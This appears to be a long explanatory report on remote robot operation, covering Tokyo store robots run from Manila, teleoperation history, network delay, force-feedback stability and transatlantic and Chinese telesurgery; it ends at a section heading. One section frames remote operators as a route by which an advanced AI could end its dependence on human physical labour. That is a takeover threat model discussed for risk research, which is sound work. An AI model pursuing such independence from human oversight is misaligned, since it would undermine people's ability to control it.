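# Remote Robot Operators as a Bridge from Human Labor to Robot Autonomy

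## What remote robot operation is and why it bears on AI risk

In teleoperation, a person who is not beside a machine controls it through a communication link. This person, the *operator*, may sit behind a lead-glass wall a metre from the machine or in an office in another country. Engineers developed the technique for work too dangerous to do by hand, such as handling radioactive material in the 1940s. Companies now also use it for ordinary jobs like stocking shelves, where a robot does most of the work by itself and a person handles the rest. Robot makers train their machines on recordings of the operators' work so that the machines will need operators less.

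### One dropped can

Robot arms restock refrigerated shelves with bottles and cans in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo. Each arm moves along a track, usually without anyone steering it. Telexistence, the Tokyo company that builds the arms, calls their control software Gordon. Gordon receives scans of the shelves, predicts from past sales which drinks will run short, and instructs the arm to pick up a product at one point and place it at another.

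The robot's software runs several recognition models side by side, according to NVIDIA, which makes the robot's processors. One of them is used only to detect drinks that have fallen over or off the shelf. When restocking fails, the system switches from what Telexistence calls Gordon mode to "Telexistence mode", in which a person controls the arm over the Internet.

That person is in Manila. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, an extract from a report by the news site Rest of World, describes an office in the city's financial district where Astro Robotics employees monitor the store robots around the clock. When a robot drops a can, an employee puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses a pair of joysticks to recover it. Gordon then resumes restocking, and the shop assistants in Tokyo don't have to leave the customers.

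Telexistence has also agreed to supply its teleoperation data, including recordings of these recoveries, to Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops general-purpose models for robots. The two companies single out drinks that have rolled over inside the shelf. They say ready-made methods could not easily automate recovery from this failure because it takes so many forms. Under the agreement, Physical Intelligence trains its models on the operators' recoveries, Telexistence puts the new models into the stores, and the robots' work there produces more data. The companies announced this loop as an aim and gave no figures for how many recoveries the robots had learned to make alone.

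Not every recording is usable for training, either. *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a later project with Telexistence. It reports a check of 183 recordings in which an operator had a robot pick up coloured blocks. Human reviewers marked 91 of them as noisy. Noisy recordings may show the robot standing idle or picking the wrong colour, or someone's hand in the picture.

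The rescue of the can is an *intervention*, in which an operator takes over from or corrects a robot that was acting by itself. The *intervention rate* is the share of tasks, items or operating time that needs one, so it matters which of those a figure refers to. When the robots first went into the stores in 2022, NVIDIA put their success rate for restocking without help at more than 98%. A busy store restocks over 1,000 drinks a day, so a 2% failure rate would mean about twenty calls for help per store per day. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a summary of the Rest of World report, reports that the robots falter "about 4% of the time". Neither account explains the difference. The newer stores may be harder, or the first figure may count drinks and the second hours.

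### The parts of the system

The store robot system has the same five parts as nearly every system of its kind: a robot, cameras, a link, an operator's station, and software that determines when to call the operator.

Telexistence splits the robot's onboard computing between two small modules. The one in the foot runs the image recognition that Gordon needs to work alone, for instance to find where to grip each kind of bottle. The one in the head sends out the camera images. A cloud service holds the sales database and the task list.

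Pictures from the robot and commands from the operator both take time to travel over the link. *One-way delay* is the time a signal takes to travel in either direction between robot and operator. *Round-trip delay* is the time from a movement of the operator's hand until its effect appears on the screen, and it is the delay the operator feels. Telexistence advertised a best case of 50 milliseconds from the robot's camera to the operator's display, including the network, but that figure covers only the pictures. Before the operator can see whether the grip has closed on a can, the command has to reach the robot, the arm has to move, and a new picture has to come back. Delay can also make an operator wearing a headset sick, because the view lags behind their body.

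Operators' equipment ranges from a screen and keyboard to gloves that pass on a sense of touch. The headset and joysticks used in Manila fall in between.

The software that calls for help gets the least attention of the five, though much of the economics depends on it. If it misses a fallen can, the shelf stays empty. If it raises too many false alarms, operators waste time checking shelves with nothing wrong. The number of robots one operator can serve at once, called the *fan-out*, depends largely on how often the software needs to call and how long each call lasts.

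### Direct control, shared control and remote assistance

News reports tend to describe any robot with a person somewhere in the background as "remote-controlled". The phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

In *direct control*, the robot continuously copies the operator's movements. If the operator's hand shakes, so does the gripper. The recovery of the can works this way.

In *shared control*, the operator gives goals or corrections and the robot's software carries out the movement. Some warehouse services use it for picking. A person marks the item to grasp in a picture of a jumbled bin, and the software plans how the arm will reach it.

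In *remote assistance*, the machine controls its own movement throughout, and a person only advises or approves. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo rely on it. For example, a car that cannot interpret a blocked lane sends a question to a remote assistant, who might suggest a way around it.

How much control an operator has is separate from how often the operator gets involved. *Remote Driving*, a guide from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguishes continuous remote driving, in which the operator drives the whole way, from event-based remote driving, in which a vehicle with autonomous functions requests a driver only when an event prevents it from continuing safely. In both cases, the person drives the vehicle once connected. The Tokyo store robots follow the event-based pattern. They run by themselves for nearly the whole day, and an operator takes full control for the short time a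 recovery takes.

The degrees of remote operation also differ in what the person contributes. Under direct control, the operator supplies the dexterity, so a robot with no skill of its own can still do useful work. Under remote assistance, the robot must already have the skill, and the person adds judgment. Someone who wants to put a clumsy robot to work therefore needs operators who control it directly, or who at least supply some of the dexterity.

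### From radioactive material to convenience stores

Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, built manipulators in the late 1940s and the 1950s so that people could handle radioactive material from behind a shield. In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, he wrote that a general-purpose manipulator needs seven motions: three to move an object through space, three to turn it, and one to grip it.

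Argonne's electric manipulator of the late 1940s had a separate switch or knob for each motion, and operators worked it slowly, by trial and error. In the better design, the operator moved a similar arm and the working arm followed it. Goertz also insisted that forces travel in both directions, so that a push on the working arm would move the operator's arm too, because he saw manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in", in which an arm that cannot yield will break what it touches.

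Goertz estimated that the paired arms did most laboratory jobs about ten times as fast as the switch-operated machine, but they were still much slower than bare hands. The Aerospace Medical Laboratory had measured one of his models and found that remote handling took six to ten times as long as doing the job directly. This is the *task-time ratio*, the time a task takes by teleoperation divided by the time it takes a person on the spot. Goertz thought the measurement made his machine look better than it was, because the testers had chosen jobs it could do. A hand could do many other jobs that the manipulator could not do in any amount of time. The same objection applies to any task-time ratio that leaves out failures.

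The early paired arms were joined by mechanical linkages, which kept the operator close to the work. Electric versions removed that limit. NASA described one whose two halves were connected only by a cable, so the working half could move around on a mobile support while the operator still felt all or part of the forces on it.

In *Telepresence* (1980), Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed spending ten to twenty years and perhaps a billion dollars to build remote hands so good that users would hardly notice the difference from their own. Workers in Botswana or India could then sell their manual skills in Japan without leaving home. Minsky thought the field had stalled since the 1950s because a good production engineer can nearly always solve a particular problem with a special jig or a redesigned part, so nobody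 has to pay for a general-purpose hand. The Tokyo robot, an arm designed almost entirely for drinks, fits that explanation fairly well.

Minsky expected the operators to become supervisors as robots improved, and computers to eventually take over the controls, because "each step toward telepresence is a step toward robots". He meant that once good mechanical hands and sensors have been built for human operators, a computer can use them too. He didn't suggest in the essay that computers might learn from the operators' movements.

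Also in 1980, Susumu Tachi, later an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, conceived "telexistence", the idea that a person could be present and act in a distant place through a robot. The company Telexistence is named after the idea, and Tachi became its chairman. One of its early prototypes was a humanoid that fed sea turtles on islands 1,000 kilometres from its user. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government article about that prototype described future convenience stores staffed by robots, whose operators would work abroad in enough time zones to keep the shops open all night. In the company's first store trial, however, the "pilot" logged into the robot from the company's own office in Tokyo, according to ERPEC News Live's *Trial operation of remote-controlled robot begins at FamilyMart store*. Automatic operation became the norm only with the company's later restocking arm, which a person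 controls only in exceptional cases.

In *Telepresence Enclosure* (2020), media scholar Paul Roquet took a darker view of the same plans, arguing that they would let rich countries use the physical labour of foreigners, and of their own elderly and disabled people, while keeping those workers where they were. The store operators in Manila fairly closely match his prediction about foreign workers.

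### Operators as teachers

From the late 2010s, robotics researchers increasingly used teleoperation to produce training data for *policies*, which are learned programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. According to AWS, the policies Telexistence runs on its robots at shop tills map the robot's observations directly to motor commands.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the camera images and motor commands from a person doing a task through a robot. Training adjusts the policy until it responds to the recorded images with roughly the commands the operator gave at that moment.

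Some operators are now employed only to record training data. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who may spend an eight-hour day pouring one cup of coffee over and over to train humanoid robots. In Manila, by contrast, the data is a by-product of work that a shop needed anyway, so it is cheaper to collect but covers only the problems that happen to arise.

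### The interest for AI risk

An AI system that acts only through computers can write software, move money and persuade people, but it still depends on people to repair the power lines and replace the servers on which it runs. How long that dependence lasts seems to depend on when robots can do such work by themselves. Remote operators matter to researchers who study the risks of advanced AI because they might reduce it sooner. A robot in the right building and an operator in another country can together supply dexterity that no robot control policy yet has. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) describes Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco startup that already offers trained operators who take control when a robot gets stuck or meets an unfamiliar object. Aktoria calls the service "Human as API", after the interfaces through which one program requests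 work from another. Its intended customers are robotics companies that would rather not hire and manage their own operators.

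## How distance and delay limit remote control

An operator in Manila can guide a robot in California through dexterous work only if images and commands cross the Pacific fast enough for the operator to correct a movement while it is happening. Distance causes part of the delay, and engineers cannot remove that part. Cameras, software, motors and network equipment cause the rest, which is the larger part in many systems.

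### The delay budget

The round-trip delay is the sum of many smaller delays. The table lists them for an operator who moves a hand controller to close a gripper on a can. If the returning image shows something unexpected, such as the can slipping, the operator needs roughly another 200 milliseconds to react before sending a new command.

| Step | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Computer reads the hand controller, 60 times a second | 8 |
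| Command crosses the Pacific | 120 |
| Robot's motors catch up with the command | 70 |
| Camera waits for its next frame, 30 a second | 17 |
| Software compresses and decompresses the video | 30 |
| Video crosses the Pacific | 120 |
| Screen waits for its next refresh, 60 a second | 8 |
| Total | 373 |

This illustrative budget combines figures from several systems. The waits for the controller, camera and screen are averages, calculated as half the interval between readings, frames or refreshes. The 30 milliseconds for compression is an assumption. The Pacific figure comes from *ROBOTURK*, in which Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used a one-way delay of 120 milliseconds to simulate a connection between the United States and China. They found that delay reasonable when they tested a real connection.

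Without the two ocean crossings, the total falls to 133 milliseconds. That is realistic for a robot in the same building, since *Teleopit* (2026), a system for steering a humanoid robot over Wi-Fi, took 50 to 150 milliseconds from the operator's movement to the first visible response.

Motor control is an easily overlooked source of delay. A typical controller pulls each joint towards a target position like a spring, but its damping resists all movement, including the movement the operator wants, so the joint trails behind a moving target. In *ExtremControl* (2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Carnegie Mellon University removed about 70 milliseconds of this lag by also sending the motors the target's speed. Their humanoid followed its operator within 54 milliseconds. They estimated the delay of ten earlier setups from published videos showing both operator and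 robot, shifting the robot's hand movements in time until they matched the operator's. The estimates ranged from 178 to more than 700 milliseconds. If controlling it across an ocean added 240 milliseconds, their humanoid would still respond sooner than six of those ten setups did with the operator in the same room.

Smoothing software can add even more delay than motors. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which collects robot training data on a large scale, warns in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) that a filter that takes less than a millisecond to compute can make the robot's motion lag by over 200 milliseconds, because it averages over past commands. The team also found that the slowest body part a task requires, typically the gripper, waist or base, limits the speed of the whole loop. It recommends measuring the delay of the complete loop and keeping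 it below about 100 milliseconds, beyond which further reductions help little.

### The speed of light in fibre

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. San Francisco and Manila are about 11,000 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds one way and 110 for the round trip. The fibre delay alone therefore exceeds the 100-millisecond recommendation, and cameras and motors add more.

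Manila and Tokyo are about 3,000 kilometres apart. A signal between them takes at least 15 milliseconds each way, or 30 for the round trip, which leaves 70 milliseconds for everything else. In terms of delay, the Philippines is a much better place for operating robots in Japan than robots in the United States.

Signals on real networks take two to three times as long as light would in a straight fibre. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) reports a median round trip of 21 milliseconds over the public Internet between institutions in two countries, 760 kilometres apart, where the minimum would have been under 8. RoboTurk's delay to China was 120 milliseconds, against a minimum of about 52. If the same ratios hold on other routes, a signal takes perhaps 125 to 150 milliseconds from San Francisco to Manila and 35 to 40 from Manila to Tokyo. Telexistence advertised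 a best case of 50 milliseconds from camera to display. That would leave only 10 to 15 milliseconds for the camera and the video software, so the delay for its operators in Manila is probably somewhat longer than advertised.

### What the robotaxi companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how long signals take to travel between a vehicle and its remote assistants. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects the answers, which are all one-way delays.

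| Company | Typical one-way delay (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | none given |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | none given |
| Nuro | 200 | none given |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | none given |
| Zoox | none listed | 333 |
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| Tesla | none given | none given |

Motional's two figures differ probably because the vehicle sends video over a mobile network, while the assistant sends back only a short message.

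In its reply, which the senator's office published with that of Aurora (2026), Waymo gives median delays and says that physical distance matters much less than "network distance". As evidence, it notes that its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 1,000 miles of fibre adds only 8 milliseconds, too little to show in a figure rounded to about 150. The senator's office objects that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds higher than its domestic delay.

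The overseas connection adds 100 milliseconds, and light's travel time accounts for only about half of that. Waymo has published no breakdown of the rest, but the usual causes are indirect undersea cable routes, traffic passing through exchange points in third countries, and a short wait at every router. Receivers also hold early packets back so that late ones can catch up. The mobile link to the car can't explain the gap, because it delays signals to Michigan and to Manila equally. RoboTurk's connection to China also had about twice the minimum delay, so Waymo's network looks ordinary.

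An extra tenth of a second of delay hardly matters for remote assistance. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds", mostly because a person has to look and decide. The car drives itself in the meantime. The company says it has never used remote driving, partly because that is far more sensitive to delay.

### Moving and waiting

Space researchers began studying early on how people cope with delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) inserted delays between an operator's control and a simple remote hand. Most operators began to "move-and-wait" without being told to. They made one movement without seeing its result, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next.

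The habit makes completion time predictable. If a task takes *T*₀ seconds without delay and requires *N* pauses for feedback, then with a round-trip delay of *d* seconds it takes about

*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N* × *d*

A ten-second task with six pauses would take 13 seconds at a delay of half a second, and 31 seconds at 3.5 seconds.

Ferrell's mechanical hand could only grasp and move in two directions. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with one of Argonne's electric arms, which copied the full motion of a human arm. He produced the delay by threading one video tape through two recorders, so that the second played back what the first had recorded 3.5 seconds earlier. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and placed a plate over a peg. All three moved, then waited to see the result, and completion time again rose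 linearly with the number of waits. The delay caused the most trouble in the last part of each task, when the object had to fit. The students' arms also drifted during the waits, and breathing was enough to spoil a fine alignment.

With shorter delays, people don't stop completely. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, subjects following a path began alternating between moving and pausing once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. Pausing slowed them down but kept them accurate. When the experimenters forced a steady pace, accuracy fell sharply, and some subjects couldn't finish within 90 seconds. Delays on a good connection between continents are well below 1.5 seconds, so an operator normally keeps moving but makes more corrections.

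### Fitts's law with delay

Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, puts a price on those corrections. It says that the time a person needs to reach a target rises with the distance and falls with the target's size. One common version measures the difficulty in bits:

*ID* = log₂(*A* / *W* + 1)

*A* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. One way to understand the law is that the hand approaches the target in a series of corrections, each of which shortens the remaining distance. A harder target needs more corrections, and each has to wait for feedback, so delay should multiply the difficulty instead of adding a fixed amount of time.

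MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, tested this with eight people who moved a mouse cursor to targets of different sizes while the computer delayed the cursor by 8, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds. The average movement took 911 milliseconds at the shortest delay and 1,493 at the longest, and the share of misses rose from 3.6% to 11.3%. A formula in which delay multiplies difficulty explained 93.5% of the variation in movement times, against 89.8% for one that simply adds the two:

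*MT* = 230 + (169 + 1.03 × *LAG*) × *ID*

*MT* is the movement time and *LAG* the round-trip delay, both in milliseconds. The paper adjusts *ID* for missed targets, but the example below does not. Reaching 30 centimetres for something 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. A target under 5 millimetres wide raises the difficulty to about 6 bits.

| Round-trip delay | 4-bit movement | 6-bit movement |
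|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 s | 1.2 s |
| 50 ms | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 250 ms | 1.9 s | 2.8 s |
| 500 ms | 3.0 s | 4.3 s |

The last two rows are extrapolations beyond the 225 milliseconds that MacKenzie and Ware tested. The formula also describes a cursor on a flat screen, which has no weight and can't knock anything over. *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, by Ware and Balakrishnan, found the same multiplication in three dimensions, though. Delay in tracking the subjects' hands was critical to how well they reached, while delay in tracking their heads mattered little. Delay therefore slows an operator much less when handling large cans on a shelf than screws in a tray, and handling small parts from another continent will add many times the delay to every task.

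### RoboTurk between California and China

Mandlekar and colleagues tested the effect of distance with RoboTurk, a system for collecting training data in which people steer a robot arm by moving a phone. Users in California steered simulated arms to fit nuts onto pegs and sort objects into bins, once through servers in Oregon, about 500 miles away, and once through servers in China, about 6,500 miles away. They completed the tasks both times. With the Chinese servers, fitting the nuts took 24 seconds longer on average and sorting took 28 seconds longer. Sorting took about 90 to 110 seconds in the team's other phone tests, so the greater distance slowed it by roughly a quarter to a third.

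A laboratory simulation of the same distance had shown no such effect. Eight students took an average of 112 seconds to sort the objects with a one-way delay of 20 milliseconds, and 106 seconds when the team artificially raised the delay to 120 milliseconds. With forty attempts per condition, the margin of error is about 16 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest slowdown but should have detected one of 28 seconds. Something other than the length of the delay must have slowed the work over the real connection, though the users described its delay as nearly constant.

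*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), an experiment with a physical robot, also found that operators were slower over a real network than a simulated one. Three operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that surgeons push through blood vessels, over local, simulated and real long-distance connections. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, even though the median one-way video delay was as high as 523 milliseconds in one condition, and the single failure was due to a fault in the robot. The task took 110.5 seconds over the real connection and 96.4 seconds over a simulated one with similar median delays. With nine attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. But two teams have now found this pattern, and a company that tests its operators only on an artificial delay may expect too much of them.

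### Tasks that cannot wait

A remote operator can handle delay by making a small movement and then waiting for an updated picture, as long as the object stays still, like a can on a shelf. A remote driver can't do this because a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in a quarter of a second.

In such tasks, performance can drop abruptly as delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated drives in which software tried to keep a car in its lane using delayed video. It did so reliably up to a one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds. Control broke down between 150 and 225 milliseconds, and few drives reached the end at longer delays. People anticipate better than this simple controller did, so their limit may be higher. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive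 Responses* (2025) found the first significant losses of speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds among people operating a mobile robot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) reviews work on remote surgery that gives a similar range, with little effect on performance up to 100 milliseconds and clearly longer times and more errors above 300.

Waymo's 250-millisecond delay from overseas, which doesn't include the time for a command to travel back, would make it hard to steer a car in traffic. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car as a last resort, but only from American offices and at no more than 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car travels about a metre in 250 milliseconds.

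### Why force feedback becomes unstable

Goertz's paired arms returned forces to the operator's hand so the operator could feel a collision. When there is a delay between the operator and the robot, this feedback can make both the hand and the robot shake.

Imagine that the robot presses on a surface of stiffness *k*, to a depth *x*. The operator ought to feel the force *k* × *x*, but feels the force from a moment earlier, since the contact has to be reported back. With a round-trip delay *d* and a hand speed *v*, and as long as the movement is slow compared with the delay, that force is

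*F*(*t*) = *k* × *x*(*t* − *d*) ≈ *k* × *x*(*t*) − *k* × *d* × *v*(*t*)

The first term is how the surface should feel, and the second is an error caused by the delay. The error weakens the resistance while the hand pushes in and strengthens the push while the hand draws back, so it acts like friction in reverse, always pushing the hand in the direction it is already moving. Unless real friction in the hand and the handle exceeds *k* × *d*, each small bounce grows into a larger one. A surface that yields a millimetre per newton is thousands of times less stiff than steel. Even so, with a delay of 250 milliseconds, the error pushes a hand moving at 10 centimetres a second with a force of 25 newtons, about the weight of two and a half litres of water.

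Robert Anderson and Mark Spong found a general remedy in *Bilateral Control of Teleoperators with Time Delay* (1989). They required the link to be *passive*, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. With *F*ₘ and *v*ₘ for the force and speed at the operator's end, and *F*ₛ and *v*ₛ for those at the robot's end, a link that starts with no stored energy is passive if

∫ (*F*ₘ*v*ₘ − *F*ₛ*v*ₛ) d*t* ≥ 0

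at every moment. A link that simply sends speeds one way and forces the other breaks this rule as soon as there is a delay. An electrical transmission line also delays signals, but creates no energy, so Anderson and Spong programmed the link to behave like one.

Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine put the idea into a convenient form in *Stable Adaptive Teleoperation* (1991). Their link transmits two mixtures of force and speed, called *wave variables*:

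*u* = (*b* × *v* + *F*) / √(2*b*)

*w* = (*b* × *v* − *F*) / √(2*b*)

The operator's station sends *u*, the robot returns *w*, and *b* is a constant that the engineer chooses. Multiplying out shows that the power *F* × *v* equals ½*u*² − ½*w*². One wave carries energy towards the robot and the other carries it back. If the one-way delay is *T*, the link at any moment contains exactly the energy of the waves still under way,

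*E*(*t*) = ½ ∫ (*u*ₘ² + *w*ₛ²) dτ, taken from *t* − *T* to *t*

and a sum of squares can't be negative. The link may hold energy for a while, but it can't create any, however long the delay.

The method that keeps the link stable also distorts what the operator feels. A large *b* makes the operator feel drag when moving the robot, and a small *b* makes hard surfaces feel soft. Both effects grow with the delay. The stability proof also assumes that the delay is constant. While the delay is growing, the link stretches the incoming wave over a longer time than it took to send. This delivers extra energy, so the software has to weaken the wave to compensate.

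Operators can also work without force feedback, but then the robot needs some way to yield. Black had switched the feedback off, and his students sometimes pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could no longer slide, without knowing why. A newer solution is to make the robot yield by itself. Maniformer compared robots that yield to contact with robots that stiffly hold their commanded position, on tasks such as those involving hinges or constant contact. The yielding robots succeeded every time, while the stiff ones succeeded 80 to 87% of the time. The yielding robots' peak contact forces were also 55 to 71% lower. Because the robot itself senses the contact and reacts to it, the operator's distance doesn't affect this response.

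### Irregular delay, lost packets and several cameras

Data packets sent at regular intervals arrive at irregular ones. Engineers usually correct this with a buffer, which holds early packets until the late ones arrive. On the 760-kilometre link in *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly*, half the round trips took under 21 milliseconds and 95% took at most 28, so 7 milliseconds of extra waiting would even out nearly all the delays. On a congested mobile network, the slowest packets can be hundreds of milliseconds late, and engineers have to choose between adding a long delay and letting the robot move jerkily.

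In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) faced this problem when they moved from simulated to physical arms, whose motors and network connections added unpredictable delays. They filtered out quick, jittery hand movements and placed the control servers close to the robots. Such filtering smooths the motion but can also bring back the lag that the Maniformer team warned about, so it has to be light.

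Some packets never arrive, and resending a lost command is usually pointless because a newer one will arrive first. In simulated tests of *TEAR* (2026), a system that divides control between a remote operator and the robot's own software, longer delay mainly slowed tasks, and moderate packet loss did little harm. Severe loss made tasks fail because the robot was acting on old or incomplete commands. Ordinary control seldom loses that many packets on a good connection. The lunar assembly link lost almost no camera pictures or commands at fewer than 100 packets a second. Only touch signals, which need 500 to 1,000 packets a second, lost more, about 0.2% in normal conditions and up to 2.1% where the wireless signal was weak.

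A two-armed robot often needs several cameras, such as one on each wrist and one or two on the whole scene. Even at modest resolution, uncompressed video from one camera takes over 600 megabits a second. If compression reduces that to 5 megabits a second, four cameras need 20, which is more than many home or mobile connections can reliably upload. Limited bandwidth also adds delay. On a 25-megabit connection, sending one compressed frame from each of the four cameras takes about 27 milliseconds. Lowering the picture quality is often an acceptable solution. RoboTurk's users worked about as fast at 0.5 megabits a second as at 2.4 because the software adjusted the compression to suit the connection, although they watched only one simulated camera.

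### Ways round delay

A *predictive display* shows the operator where the robot will be rather than where the delayed video shows it. The operator's computer holds a model of the arm, applies each command to the model immediately, and draws the result over the video as a transparent outline. The operator steers the outline, and the real arm follows a moment later. Antal Bejczy and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described such a "phantom robot" in 1990. The method works well for moving through empty space, because the geometry of the arm is known exactly. It works worse at contact, when the computer would also have to predict how a can will roll or a cloth will fold. Contact is also where Black found that delay does the most harm.

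A simpler method is to scale down the operator's movements, so that moving the hand 10 centimetres moves the robot, say, 3. With a 250-millisecond delay, a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 5 centimetres before the operator sees the result. Scaling reduces the robot's overshoot in proportion, but it also makes long movements tedious. In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) found that the best scale for a given delay differs from person to person, and proposed fitting it to each user.

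Shared control reduces the number of times an operator must pause for feedback. An operator who leaves the reaching to software waits once or twice, while one who guides the gripper directly may wait ten times. In Ferrell's terms, *N* falls while *d* stays the same. Engineers who plan for the Moon have little choice but to work this way, and the lunar assembly project deliberately increased its round-trip delay to three seconds to practise it. Shared control doesn't help a robot that can't yet reach and grasp by itself.

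Every remote robot also needs a way to respond on its own when the link fails. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks are meant to leave the road safely if nobody answers their request for help. In TEAR, a learned policy on the robot can take over when the connection deteriorates. An arm without such a policy can at least hold still, which is safe if it is holding a can but less safe if it is helping a person carry something.

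## Remote hands in surgery, nuclear plants, the seabed and space

Surgeons, nuclear engineers, underwater vehicle pilots and astronauts use remote hands for work in which a mistake can have serious consequences. They can use good communication links, special tools and months of rehearsal, so their results show roughly how much dexterity operators can keep at a distance under the best conditions. They also have a lot of help beside the robot.

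### From New York to Strasbourg

On 7 September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) describes it as the world's first long-distance operation on a human. The surgeons used a console to control three robot arms in the operating room, two with instruments and one with the camera. They saw the result of each movement after a constant delay of 155 milliseconds. Their earlier research had suggested that delays of up to about 300 milliseconds would be safe.

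The link was unusually good. The signals' round trip was more than 14,000 kilometres. Light in fibre needs at least 70 milliseconds to cover that distance, and the network took only about 80. Video coding and other processing caused the rest of the delay. France Telecom reserved 10 megabits a second for the operation, gave the robot's commands priority over the pictures, and kept an identical backup line ready. Its monitoring equipment detected no lost packets. A line of this kind cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the robot cost about $1 million. The surgeons had planned to work from a major American hospital, but most lacked the connection, so they operated from a France Telecom office.

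A team in Strasbourg did much of the operation. They inflated the patient's abdomen, inserted the tubes for the instruments, positioned the robot arms, exposed the gallbladder and placed the clips. The surgeons in New York cut the gallbladder free, and the Strasbourg team then took it out in a plastic bag and closed the incisions. The two teams stayed on the phone to coordinate the electric current that seals blood vessels.

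Inserting the tubes and positioning the arms took 16 minutes, and removing the gallbladder took 54, including about ten for changing the robot's instruments. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, setting up and closing down the equipment took 69 minutes, and the team chose a low-risk operation and a patient who was not acutely ill. *Oceans apart, but surgery succeeds*, in Science News, reports that two more surgeons stood by near the patient. The surgeons in New York showed that fine cutting can be done across an ocean, but they didn't save the hospital in Strasbourg any labour.

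### Telesurgery against local robotic surgery

For the next two decades, surgeons mostly published single cases and small series. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, a review of this work, found no randomized trials. In one series it covers, surgeons operated on 29 patients with kidney tumours over a 5G mobile network, typically from less than 200 kilometres away, with a total delay of 176 milliseconds. In another, surgeons in Beijing and on the southern island of Hainan operated on six patients 3,000 kilometres away, with a total delay of 171 milliseconds. The two teams used different robots, but the similar delays suggest that cameras and video software added more delay than distance did.

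*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended such work to several hospitals, still without a comparison group. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to a surgeon in another city or one in the same hospital. Both groups of surgeons used a robot. The patients needed their prostate or part of a kidney removed because of a tumour. Nine withdrew, most because they preferred an American robot, which left 63 operations.

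| | Remote surgeon | Local surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Operations carried out | 32 | 31 |
| Successful | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Tumour cells at the cut edge | 3% | 16% |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |

An operation counted as successful if it went to plan, injured no large vessel or neighbouring organ, and was neither postponed because of a fault nor switched to another method. In the remote group, handing over to the local surgeon would also have counted as a failure. The only failure was in the local group, where a piece of equipment crushed one of the robot's cables before the patient was under anaesthetic. The serious complication was a heart attack not directly related to the surgery. The differences in operating time and in tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue could be due to chance.

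Wang and colleagues decided beforehand that telesurgery would pass if its success rate was at most 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery, and it passed easily. But the trial was small, and 32 operations without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The surgical teams also judged success themselves, using criteria fixed in advance, and at least one author worked for the robot's manufacturer.

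Every connection ran between Beijing and another hospital 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. The average round trip over the reserved lines took 20 to 47.5 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for light in fibre, but the delay was very steady. On three of the four routes, its standard deviation was below a tenth of a millisecond. These figures exclude delays from the camera, the video software and the robot. The earlier series of six patients used the same model of robot, so the delay the surgeons felt in the trial may have been nearer 170 milliseconds.

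Every surgeon in the trial had already performed more than 500 robot-assisted operations. Engineers tested the lines before each session, and a local surgeon was ready to take over the robot from a backup console in the patient's operating room. No local surgeon had to take over. A hospital that follows this protocol still needs a surgeon in the room, but it gains access to a better or more specialized one elsewhere.

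### Hot cells and the JET reactor

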